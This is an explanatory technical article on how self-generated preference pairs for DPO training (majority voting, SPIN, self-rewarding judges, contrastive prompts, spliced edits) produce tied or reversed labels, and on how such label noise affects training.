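# False negatives and label noise in self-generated preference pairs

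## Preference pairs made without labels, and how they can be wrong

A large language model usually learns first to predict text from a very large corpus and then to imitate good answers. After that, it often learns from comparisons called preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen (better) and the other marked rejected (worse). Traditionally, human annotators read both responses and decide which is better.

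A self-generated preference pair is made without human comparisons or known correct answers. At least one of its responses comes from the model being trained. The responses are marked as chosen or rejected based on a vote among the model's own samples, the model's own judgement, or how the responses were produced. These marks are sometimes wrong. A rejected response that is as good as the chosen one, or better, is a false negative, and training on it wrongly lowers its probability.

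### From a comparison to a loss

The standard mathematical account of comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), the reward, and makes the outcome of a comparison depend only on the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

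Earlier methods fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons and then used reinforcement learning to steer the language model towards high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the reward model, and their method, DPO, is the one that most work on self-generated pairs builds on. The derivation starts from the same goal as reinforcement learning, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the divergence between the trained model π and a reference model π_ref. The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the language model as it stood before preference training. The number β sets the price of moving away from it. For a given reward, the best model under this goal has a closed form,

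π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

in which Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). All responses to one prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, and put the model in training in place of π*. The reward difference that the Bradley–Terry model needs is then

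m = β · { log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] }.

The margin m is β times the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' gains in log-probability over the reference model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the preference recorded in the data has probability σ(m), and DPO minimises the loss −log σ(m).

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected response by 3. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, the implied probability that the chosen response is preferred is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it.

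### What one update does

The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so only the two log-probabilities under π change with the parameters. One step of gradient descent therefore moves the parameters in the direction

β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)].

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the factor σ(−m) sets the strength of the update. At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. A pair that the model already ranks as marked, with a margin of 3, has weight 0.05, while one that it ranks the opposite way, with a margin of −3, has weight 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important in practice because a version without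 it could make the model degenerate. But the formula can't distinguish a pair the model has yet to learn from a wrongly marked pair. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, point out that wrongly marked pairs often have large negative margins, where the weight is greatest.

In practice, training also doesn't always change each response's probability in the direction given by the bracket. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, first took a single gradient step on one pair. As the formula predicts, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated responses hardly changed. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. When they took the step on a whole dataset, many of the chosen responses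 became less likely, because an update for one response also affects the probabilities of similar responses.

Preference training can make the chosen response less likely, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall while both lose probability, provided the rejected one loses more. In an experiment with one prompt and one-word answers, training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". Their analysis found that the chosen response tends to lose more probability when the model's internal representations of the two responses are more similar. Two samples from one model on one problem can be very similar, so self-generated pairs seem exposed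 to this effect even when every response is marked correctly.

### Why anyone makes pairs without labels

The most obvious reason to make preference pairs without human labels is cost. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human-labelled pair costs about $1.30, based on an earlier project that paid its crowdworkers at least $60,000. Its synthetic pairs cost one cent each for a helpfulness task and two cents for summarization, with an 8-billion-parameter model writing both responses and a larger model judging them. The human figure is rough. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large annotation effort with a small trained team, gives $0.10 to $0.70 and between ten seconds and five minutes of work per pair. At those prices, a human pair costs roughly 5 to 70 times as much as the same synthetic pairs (derived), compared with about 130 times using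 the helpfulness figures from *Human or Synthetic?*.

In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, training on a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic data also produced high win rates. Human data matched those rates on helpfulness only at roughly a hundred times the budget, and did not match them on summarization at any budget they tried. However, a language model scored the wins, and the models in training had not written the responses, so the pairs were synthetic but not self-generated. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used self-generated pairs, which they labeled by a vote over the model's own final answers. Two rounds of training raised Llama-3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 41.2% to 63.9%, compared with 64.3% when training had access to the correct answers.

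The other reason is that a trustworthy human comparison may not exist. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that an annotator can easily miss the one false statement in a response with many factual statements, and may judge by writing style instead. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports that people did worse than a model at telling which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators reached about 60% accuracy. The model reached 80% with labels it had produced itself, by searching for a set of labels that were consistent and predictable from one another. This matched its accuracy with the true labels.

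Such successes are limited evidence of how well the method works on the problems it is meant for, which have no true labels. Wen and colleagues could compute the 80% only because true labels existed. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test sets are too easy, because truth is their most conspicuous feature, right and wrong examples are about equally common, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets without these properties and found no technique that performed reliably on them. Their experiments concern true-or-false judgements rather than DPO, but a model that labels its own pairs has to make similar judgements.

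### Tied and reversed pairs

Take a simple problem. Pens cost $3 and notebooks cost $5; what do four pens and two notebooks cost? The answer is $22. Suppose a model writes three solutions:

- A: "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12. Two notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 10. The total is 22."
- B: "The notebooks come to 10 and the pens to 12, so the bill is 22."
- C: "Four pens cost 12. Adding 5 for the notebooks gives 17."

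If A is chosen and C is rejected, the pair is in the right order. If A is chosen and B is rejected, the pair is tied, because both solutions are correct and differ only in wording, so neither order would be right. If C is chosen and A is rejected, the pair is reversed, because the rejected response is the better one. Tied and reversed pairs both contain false negatives, but swapping the chosen and rejected responses fixes only the reversed pairs.

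Whether a pair is tied depends on the standard. A and B are equal if only the final answer counts, but a teacher who wants every step shown might prefer A. Mathematics at least has a standard that people share. People agree less on how to judge open-ended tasks, so a "wrong" mark there relies on an unsettled standard. In a check by Banerjee and colleagues, two annotators agreed on 80% of 50 helpfulness comparisons and on only 60% of 50 summarization comparisons.

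Ties are common even among responses from different models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two models. The median share of ties was 11.4% across pairs of models, and 21.1% where the two models were closely matched. The higher figure is probably the better guide for self-generated pairs, though a rough one, because two samples from a single model are about as closely matched as responses can be. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for ties, since the probabilities of its two outcomes always sum to one. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, observes that reward models fitted in this way often give tied pairs sizeable reward differences, as if one side had clearly won. It extends the model to include ties as a third outcome. Standard DPO data has no such option, so one response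 in a tied pair must still be labeled as chosen and the other as rejected.

### Two rates that measure different things

The noise rate, ε, is the share of pairs that are reversed, not counting ties. The share of good samples, τ, is the probability that an unlabeled sample drawn from the pool and used as a negative, or rejected response, is actually good. The term τ comes from contrastive representation learning, a family of methods that learn by telling similar items from dissimilar ones, and is usually called the class prior there.

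In the pens and notebooks problem, τ and ε can be very different. Suppose that the model solves the problem on 70% of its tries, independently each time, and that all wrong solutions count as equally bad. A vote among many samples picks 22, the right answer, so the chosen response is correct. The rejected response is drawn at random and is correct 70% of the time, so τ is 0.7. But ε is zero because no pair is reversed, and all the errors are ties.

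Suppose instead that there is no vote. Both responses are drawn at random from the same pool, with τ still 0.7, and a coin flip decides which one is marked as preferred. One response is right and the other wrong in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of pairs, and the coin flip reverses half of them, so ε is 0.21.

In the last case, the problem is harder for the model. It succeeds on only 30% of its tries, and most of its failures repeat the slip in solution C, so 17 wins the vote. A randomly drawn rejected response is correct 30% of the time, and the pair is then reversed. Compared with the first case, τ falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and ε rises from 0 to 0.3.

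| Case (all figures derived) | Right order | Tied | Reversed (ε) | Good samples (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote picks 22, rejected response drawn at random | 30% | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| Both drawn at random, coin decides | 21% | 58% | 21% | 70% |
| Vote picks 17, rejected response drawn at random | 0% | 70% | 30% | 30% |

In the ties in the last row, both solutions are wrong. These ties are false negatives by definition, since the rejected response is as good as the chosen one, but τ excludes them because neither solution is good. A single number for "label noise" would not show these distinctions.

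The literature on noisy preferences mostly describes the noise by a flip rate, ε, which the noise-robust versions of DPO take as an input. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) defines ε as the probability, below one half, that a true preference is flipped before the learner receives it. The true preference is itself drawn from a Bradley–Terry model, so the weaker response sometimes wins without a flip. With a reward lead of 1, the better response wins 73% of clean comparisons; a flip rate of 0.2 lowers that to 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27, or about 64% (derived). Wang and colleagues assume instead that the better response always wins before the noise, which makes the flip rate equal to the share of reversed pairs. That assumption is natural for problems with one correct answer. They cite a range of 20% to 40% for noisy pairs in real preference datasets and attribute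 the errors to human carelessness, bias and lack of expertise, so human labels are not a clean baseline either.

Random noise reverses each pair with the same probability. With instance-dependent noise, that probability varies with the prompt and the responses, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives each pair its own flip probability, ε.

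## How often the rejected answer is as good as the chosen one

The share of tied and reversed pairs depends on how the pairs are made. Researchers have seldom counted the wrong labels, so for some methods we have to estimate the share using simple probability.

### Voting over the model's own answers

Self-Consistency Preference Optimization (ScPO), a voting method by Prasad and colleagues, needs only a set of problems. For each problem, the current model writes eight responses at a sampling temperature of 0.7 (a higher temperature makes the word choices more random). A program extracts the final answers and counts how many responses share each one. ScPO pairs a response that has the most frequent answer, as the chosen one, with a response that has the least frequent answer, as the rejected one. It keeps the pair only if the most frequent answer reaches a threshold, which was half of the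 votes in the first round of training on mathematics. The model also writes new problems, and the threshold removes those on which no answer gets enough votes.

Clearer votes count for more in the loss. With V for the number of votes and k for the number of responses, each pair has the weight

w = [V(y⁺) − V(y⁻)] / k,

and the loss is

−w · log σ(m) − (α · w / |y⁺|) · log π(y⁺|x).

The first term is DPO's loss multiplied by w. The second term, weighted by α, directly raises the probability of the chosen response, whose length is |y⁺|. If six of eight responses give the same answer and the remaining two give two other answers, w is (6 − 1)/8, or about 0.63.

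The vote works if mistakes scatter while correct solutions agree. It fails when most attempts arrive at the same wrong answer. Take a question with only two possible answers and let the model answer it eight times, independently, with probability p of being right each time. The number of right answers then follows the binomial distribution:

P(j right answers) = C(8, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(8−j).

At p = 0.7, the wrong answer wins the vote on 5.8% of prompts, which reverses the pair, and the vote ties four to four on another 13.6% (all figures for this example are derived). Excluding ties, 6.7% of pairs are reversed. Excluding unanimous votes as well, since they leave no second answer to reject, raises this to 7.2%. At p = 0.4, the wrong answer is more common than the right one, and 77% of the remaining pairs are reversed, whether or not unanimous votes are excluded.

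A large majority is reassuring only if the model is right more often than not:

| Vote | ScPO weight | Reversed if p = 0.7 | Reversed if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 3 | 0.25 | 15.5% | 69.2% |
| 6 to 2 | 0.50 | 3.3% | 83.5% |
| 7 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.6% | 91.9% |

Weighting pairs by the vote helps on the easier question and hurts on the harder one. At p = 0.7, 7.2% of pairs are reversed, and they carry only 4.7% of the total weight. At p = 0.4, 77% are reversed, and they carry 81%. A real training set mixes both kinds of question. If nine questions in ten have p = 0.7 and the tenth has p = 0.4, about 14% of all pairs are reversed, and just over half of those come from the harder questions.

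Drawing more samples does not solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a two-answer vote into two parts. The answer that would win with unlimited samples may itself be wrong, and a vote with m samples may miss that answer by chance. If each sample is correct with probability p, the probability of a chance miss is at most exp(−2m(p − ½)²), which shrinks quickly as m grows, but more samples do not correct a wrong long-run majority. With 101 samples, the bound implies that the vote's error is below 0.1% at p = 0.7 and above 86% at p = 0.4 (derived). Wang and colleagues add that a wrong long-run majority generally cannot be detected without outside information, because a decisive vote looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

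Most mathematics problems have many possible answers, so the two responses in a pair can be tied. If the most frequent and least frequent answers are both wrong, neither solution deserves to be marked as chosen. Prasad and colleagues measured the quality of their pairs on MATH, a set of competition problems, using correct answers they had not used in training. For several vote thresholds, they reported how much more often the chosen response was right than the rejected one.

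This accuracy gap limits the noise rate to a range. The gap equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share reversed. Since right, tied and reversed pairs add up to 100%, subtracting the gap from 100% leaves the tied share plus twice the reversed share. The share of false negatives is therefore between half of that remainder, if every false negative is a reversed pair, and all of it, if every one is a tie.

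| Votes required | Pairs | Accuracy gap | False negatives (derived) | Test accuracy after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 41–82% | 15.4% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 28–56% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 22–43% | 17.4% |
| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 16–32% | 14.8% |

With eight responses, the 10% threshold excludes nothing, since a single vote is 12.5%. The top row therefore describes voting without a filter, and at least two in five of its pairs contain a false negative. Most of these false negatives are probably ties. On the test problems, the untrained model's majority answer was right only 18.2% of the time. If the training problems were about as hard, a gap of 18 points would mean that almost no rejected responses were right, so nearly all the false negatives would be pairs of wrong answers (derived).

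Stricter voting made the pairs cleaner but left fewer of them. The 50% threshold produced the best model, and Prasad and colleagues suspect that the 700 pairs remaining at 70% were too few and too uniform to train on.

The paper's appendix reports how well a response's vote tracks its correctness, using Somers' D, a measure of rank association that is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one. Somers' D was 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on MATH and 0.92 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. On GSM8K it rose from 0.39 with two responses to 0.89 with sixteen. These figures are for the votes of single responses, so they only indirectly support weighting by the difference between two votes. A direct comparison of training with and without the weights gives better support. Removing the weights lowered accuracy after the first round from 61.0% to 58.5% on GSM8K and from 17.4% to 15.9% on MATH. After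 the second round, the weights raised accuracy by about one point on each.

Over two rounds, ScPO raised accuracy on MATH from 14.5% to 17.4% and then 19.7%. A method trained with the correct answers reached 20.3%. On GSM8K, most of the gain came in the first round, which raised accuracy to 61.0%. Training the model to imitate the majority solutions, without rejected responses, gave 56.7% on GSM8K and 17.0% on MATH after two rounds. The rejected responses therefore seem useful even though many are no worse than the chosen ones, but ScPO and imitation also weight examples differently.

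The vote also becomes less useful after a round of ScPO, because the model's answers agree more often, and on many problems all eight are the same. For the second round, Prasad and colleagues raised the threshold to 70% on GSM8K and 60% on MATH, and drew eight more responses at a temperature of 1.2 to find something to reject. They offer three likely reasons for the growing agreement: the model is more accurate, preference training reduces variety, and ScPO teaches the model to give its own majority answer every time. Only the increase in accuracy makes a vote more trustworthy. If the agreed answer is right, any different answer among the extra responses is wrong, and the pair is labeled correctly. If it is wrong, the extra responses may include the right answer, and ScPO would then train the model against it.

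More accurate labels don't always produce a better model. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained a model to judge answers about images, using the majority answer from 16 samples as the chosen answer and a random different answer as the rejected one. On two benchmarks, this judge scored an average of 8.6% and 9.5% higher than one trained on pairs selected using the correct answers. Part of the advantage came from having more pairs, but some remained when the two sets were the same size.

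### Competing against a reference text

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN. The method starts from prompts with reference responses, as ordinary fine-tuning does, and the model writes its own response to each prompt. SPIN always treats the reference as the chosen response and the model's own as the rejected one, without comparing their quality. Training uses a loss of the same form as DPO's, and the improved model writes the rejected responses for the next round.

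SPIN marks the model's own answer as the loser, which is reasonable while the model is clearly worse than the reference. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the question is how most commuters in Southampton travel. The reference answer includes a caveat that it has no current data and names buses as historically the most popular choice. Before SPIN training, the model gives exact percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking, which are probably invented. After training, its answer includes a similar caveat and describes the city's transport in more detail than the reference does. Many readers would call that answer as good or better, but SPIN would still mark it as the loser in a further round.

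The rates are easy to work out when responses are simply right or wrong. If the reference is right with probability q and the model with probability p, independently, then

right order = q(1 − p), reversed = p(1 − q),

and the remaining pairs are tied. Take references that are right 90% of the time. When the model is right half the time, 45% of pairs are in the right order, 5% are reversed and 50% are tied (derived). When the model reaches 90% as well, the first two shares are both 9%, and the other 82% of pairs are tied. At 95%, reversed pairs outnumber correctly ordered ones by more than two to one.

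The middle case holds more generally. If the model's responses and the references follow the same distribution, swapping them changes nothing, so under any measure of quality the reference is better exactly as often as it is worse, and the mark carries no information about which is better. Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN's training settles only when the two distributions match, so the method moves towards this point as it trains. They also acknowledge that a fixed set of references limits what the model can learn.

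Their results are consistent with this. The average score across six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2. The first round added 2.7 points, the second added 1.3, and the gain was close to zero by the last. OpenAI's models wrote the reference dialogues in this experiment, so the ceiling was the quality of model-written text rather than human writing.

Later papers report that SPIN can also reduce performance. In *SPACE* (2025), SPIN and two variants with different loss functions all improved on the base model at first, then declined. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested SPIN for comparison in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, using AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares responses with those of a fixed opponent. The length-adjusted win rate fell from 8.7% to 5.6% in the first round and recovered only to 7.1% in the second.

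*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation. If the model reproduces the reference word for word, the margin is zero whatever the parameters are, so the loss is constant and any model minimises it. The paper connects this to unstable training. Exact copies are an extreme case, however, and two different texts of equal quality still produce an update. The proposed remedy adds a comparison between the current model's response and one from the original model, which should stay different for longer. All three of these papers propose a rival to SPIN, and we can't tell from falling scores alone how many of SPIN's pairs were wrong, since the decline might also come from overtraining or poor references.

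### The model as its own judge

Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. The model first learns from examples of good answers and examples of graded answers. It then writes several responses to each new prompt and scores them using written grading instructions. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. The model trains on these pairs with DPO, and the new version writes and grades the next set of responses.

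Unlike voting, this recipe does not need a short final answer that a program can compare, so it also works for essays and advice. It fails when the judge misreads quality or the responses hardly differ. A judge that awards whole points often gives equal scores. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), two versions of Mistral-7B wrote four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and scored them in whole points. This produced between 2,957 and 3,696 pairs, depending on the model and round, while methods with finer scores used 4,000. Ties seem to account for the roughly 300 to 1,050 missing pairs per round (derived). Even after tied pairs are dropped, some of the remaining pairs may contain equally good responses that the judge scored one point apart.

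*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B as judges before any further training. On four benchmarks, the models picked the better response between 63% and 82% of the time. On a fifth, JudgeBench, they scored 50% and 54%, but under a stricter rule that requires the right verdict with the responses in both orders. Random guessing would score 25% under that rule (derived). The larger model did slightly better on every benchmark.

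These error rates don't carry over directly to self-rewarding. In the benchmarks, other models wrote the responses, and one response in each pair was supposed to be better. A model that judges its own samples often has to compare responses that are closer in quality, and the misconceptions that led to its mistakes may also lead it to miss them. But self-rewarding pairs the best and worst of several responses, which should be easier to tell apart than a random pair.

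Judge accuracy is also a poor guide to how often pairs are tied. Suppose a model solves a problem on 70% of its tries, and a judge passes or fails each solution with 80% accuracy, independently of everything else. If we pair a solution that passed with one that failed, the one that passed is right with probability 0.56/0.62, or 90%. The one that failed is still right with probability 0.14/0.38, or 37%, because the model produces so many right solutions that the 20% the judge wrongly fails make up much of the failed group. The resulting pairs are in the right order 57% of the time, tied 39% and reversed only 3.6% (derived). So a good judge can give a low noise rate and still produce a false negative, meaning a rejected answer at least as good as the chosen one, in more than two pairs out of five.

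If the model solves the problem on only 40% of its tries, the same judge gives 3.9% reversed pairs and 34% ties. The reversed share hardly changes, whereas with voting on the two-answer question it rose from 7% to 77%. The difference comes from assuming that the judge's errors are independent of the solver's, which is hard to believe when they are the same model. Prasad and colleagues chose voting because earlier work found that language models are poor at checking their own solutions to complex problems. In their tests, a separately trained reward model also reversed more pairs than voting did on all three datasets, while voting produced more ties, which ScPO gives zero weight.

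Chosen and rejected responses become more alike over repeated rounds of training. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* tracked pairs from Llama3.1-8B and used GPT-4o-mini to score every response, so that the standard stayed the same. Over the rounds, the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of them grew more similar. The worst of several responses improves along with the best, so a larger share of the pairs is probably close to tied. However, the average gap doesn't show how many pairs were tied or reversed.

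The same paper restores the contrast by taking the rejected response from the original model whenever its worst response scores lower than the current model's. It also takes the chosen response from a temporarily improved model when that response scores higher. With a similar amount of computation, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 19.7% to 29.4%. The current model still does all the scoring, though, so wider contrasts don't protect against a judge that gives high scores for the wrong qualities. Other methods, such as CREAM, give a ranking less weight when two versions of the judge rank the responses differently.

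### Responses made worse on purpose

*RLCD* (2023) tries to produce a bad response deliberately. It has the model answer the same request under two prompts, one that encourages a good response, such as a harmless one, and one that encourages the opposite. The response to the first prompt is automatically labeled as better, without a judge reading either response. As a check, *RLCD* also generated both responses with the first prompt and had a model label them afterwards. The results suggested that the contrast between the prompts matters, rather than the wording of the good prompt.

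When the bad prompt has no effect, both responses come from nearly the same distribution, and the mark is again no better than chance. This can happen because models trained to be helpful may ignore an instruction to be unhelpful, and because even a careless answer to an easy question can be right. Suppose the model ignores the bad prompt on one request in five and otherwise always writes a worse response. If it solves 70% of the problems under the good prompt, the ignored requests alone cause 4.2% of all pairs to be reversed and 11.6% to be tied (derived). A more extreme prompt would lower these figures, but it could also produce rejected responses so bad that the model has little to learn from them.

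Editing only part of a response keeps the rejected answer closer to the chosen one. In *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (2024), Yin, Wang and colleagues split a reference response into a beginning, a middle and an end. A slowly updated copy of the model uses the prompt and the beginning to write a new middle. The rejected response combines this new middle with the original beginning and end. In their example about ATP, the molecule that supplies energy to cells, the reference explains that breaking ATP down releases energy, but the new middle wrongly describes ATP as a reserve for when other sources run out. The pair is useful because the two texts differ mainly in this error.

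The method doesn't check that the new middle is worse. In solution A to the pens and notebooks problem, the middle sentence is "Two notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 10." If the model replaces it with "The notebooks come to 10", the solution is just as good and the pair is tied. If it writes "The notebooks cost 5", the old ending still gives the right total of 22, so the pair is tied if only the final answer counts but in the right order if every step counts. The splice can also make a good sentence read badly, because the model writes the new middle without seeing the ending that follows it. The rejected response is then worse because of the poor fit, not because the new sentence contains a mistake.

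Yin and colleagues note that the new segments improve as the model does, and they welcome the gradual increase in difficulty. This improvement also makes false negatives more likely, for the same reason as in SPIN. Their models still matched or beat ones trained by DPO on ready-made pairs, across benchmarks of question answering, instruction following and conversation. That supports the method as a whole, but benchmark scores don't show which edits introduced an error and which only reworded a correct sentence.

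## What reversed and tied pairs do to training

A benchmark score reflects the whole training method, including the effect of wrong pairs. To isolate that effect, researchers work out which margins the loss favours, or reverse a known share of pairs and measure the damage.

### Where random flips move the optimum

Take two responses, y₁ and y₂, and let P be the Bradley–Terry probability that y₁ wins a clean comparison. Random noise then flips the result with probability ε, which is below one half. The data show a win for y₁ if it won and no flip occurred, or if it lost and a flip did occur. The probability of this is

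q = P(1 − ε) + (1 − P)ε = P + (1 − 2P)ε.

The model's probability that y₁ is better is p = σ(m). Over many recorded comparisons of the same two responses, DPO's average loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero at p = q. With noisy data, DPO's optimum is therefore p = P + (1 − 2P)ε instead of P. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this theorem in the same way.

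If P is 0.9 and the flip rate ε is 0.2, the optimum is 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.74. The better response still ranks first, but the margin shrinks from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. In general, the noise multiplies the distance between the probability and one half by 1 − 2ε, so the better response still ranks first at any flip rate below 50%.

| Flip rate | Best margin if P = 0.6 | if P = 0.9 | if P = 0.99 |
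|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 1.52 | 2.11 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Flipped labels shrink the margin most for the clearest preferences (all figures in the table are derived). The margins for P = 0.9 and P = 0.99 are 2.4 apart without noise, but only 0.3 apart with 20% of labels flipped. If the better response always wins a clean comparison, as with problems that have one right answer, no finite margin minimizes the loss without noise. With 20% of labels flipped, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 4, or 1.39.

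A smaller margin matters because it determines how far the final model favours the better response. Rearranging the definition of the margin gives

π(y₁|x)/π(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp(m/β).

Suppose the reference model gives both responses the same probability and β is 0.5. With a margin of 2.20, the trained model generates the better response 81 times as often as the worse one. With a margin of 1.05, that ratio falls to 8, and the worse response's share of the two rises from 1.2% to 11% (derived). With β at 0.1, the ratios are 3.5 billion and 35,000, so the noise would make no practical difference to this pair. Lowering β can therefore offset the noise, but no single value offsets it for every pair. At a flip rate of 20%, β would have to fall by 41% for the pair with P = 0.6 and by 71% for the pair with P = 0.99.

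### Why training suffers even when the order survives

The theorem assumes enough data for the reversed labels to average out. In practice, most pairs appear in the dataset once, with one label. The loss on a reversed pair keeps falling as the model learns to prefer the worse response, so a large enough model can memorise the error.

Results from Liang and colleagues fit this explanation. They randomly flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in three preference datasets and trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B with DPO. For one dataset, TL;DR, the models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with the dataset's chosen ones. Without added flips, a second pass over the data raised Llama's win rate from 49.0% to 53.6%. With 20% flips, Llama's win rate fell from 42.4% after one pass to 39.2% after three, and Mistral's fell from 56.8% to 48.6%. The losses of flipped and unflipped pairs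 also became more alike between the first and second pass, as expected if the model were learning the flipped labels too.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested two forms of stronger regularisation: a larger β and more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The larger β generally failed to reduce the harm from noise and sometimes increased it, and more dropout clearly lowered performance. Stronger regularisation makes individual examples harder to memorise, so these results suggest that memorisation is not the whole problem.

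Flips also weaken the signal in each label, so a limited dataset can favor the wrong response by chance. The signal shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate, and the number of labels needed to detect it grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². This factor is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45% (derived), so a small increase in the flip rate matters much more near 50% than near zero.

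Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derive a similar dependence for a model that has taken a limited number of training steps. Their analysis, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2026, covers DPO and two relatives that replace its logistic loss with a squared or a hinge loss. It assumes only two possible responses. The prompts form two clusters in the model's internal representation, and a different response is right for each cluster. The number γ measures how tightly each cluster gathers around its centre. With N training pairs, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays close to zero as long as

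ε ≤ ½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) ),

provided the clusters point in sufficiently different directions. The O hides a constant, so the formula gives no usable threshold for a real dataset, but it does show that more data and tighter clusters let the model tolerate more noise. For loose clusters, N has to grow at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors. At ε = ½ the model is wrong on half of new pairs, and just below that rate its error rises roughly in a straight line.

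The same paper tested this on sets of statements about a model's behaviour, with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped. The experiments trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, although the cleanest version of the theory concerns a simpler model. Accuracy held up to a higher noise rate for statements about making acausal trades than for statements about removing safety precautions. The distance between the average representations of positive and negative examples was 18.3 for the acausal trade statements and 5.1 for the safety precaution statements. Across three Llama models, greater separation was also associated with greater robustness to label noise.

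Two behaviours are too few to show that separation was the cause, since the sets may differ in other ways. But if the result also holds for self-generated pairs, whose responses are often similar, the same share of reversed pairs may do more harm there than in a dataset with more contrast.

### How much damage researchers have measured

The best-known figure, from the abstract of Gao and colleagues' paper, is that 10 percentage points more noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. In the paper's experiments, the drop was that steep only at noise rates above 40%, where another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Below 30%, the same increase lowered it by fewer than 10 points. Later papers, including *ROPO*, repeat the 30-point figure without mentioning that it applies only at high noise rates.

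The design resembled self-generated training in that a model, T5-Large (770 million parameters), wrote the responses. It wrote eight for each prompt, and the experimenters grouped them at random into four pairs. A larger reward model labeled the better response in each pair, and a noise process then flipped some of the labels. The experimenters later used the same reward model to judge whether the trained model's responses were better than the starting model's. Because the reward model defined which response was better, the original labels contained no errors and every flip introduced one, but its judgments may differ from a person's.

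DPO trained with 45% noise still beat the starting model on both summarisation and dialogue. With fully random labels, its win rate against the starting model fell below one half. Gao and colleagues also tried noise that was more likely to reverse close pairs and found no significant difference in harm at the same noise rates.

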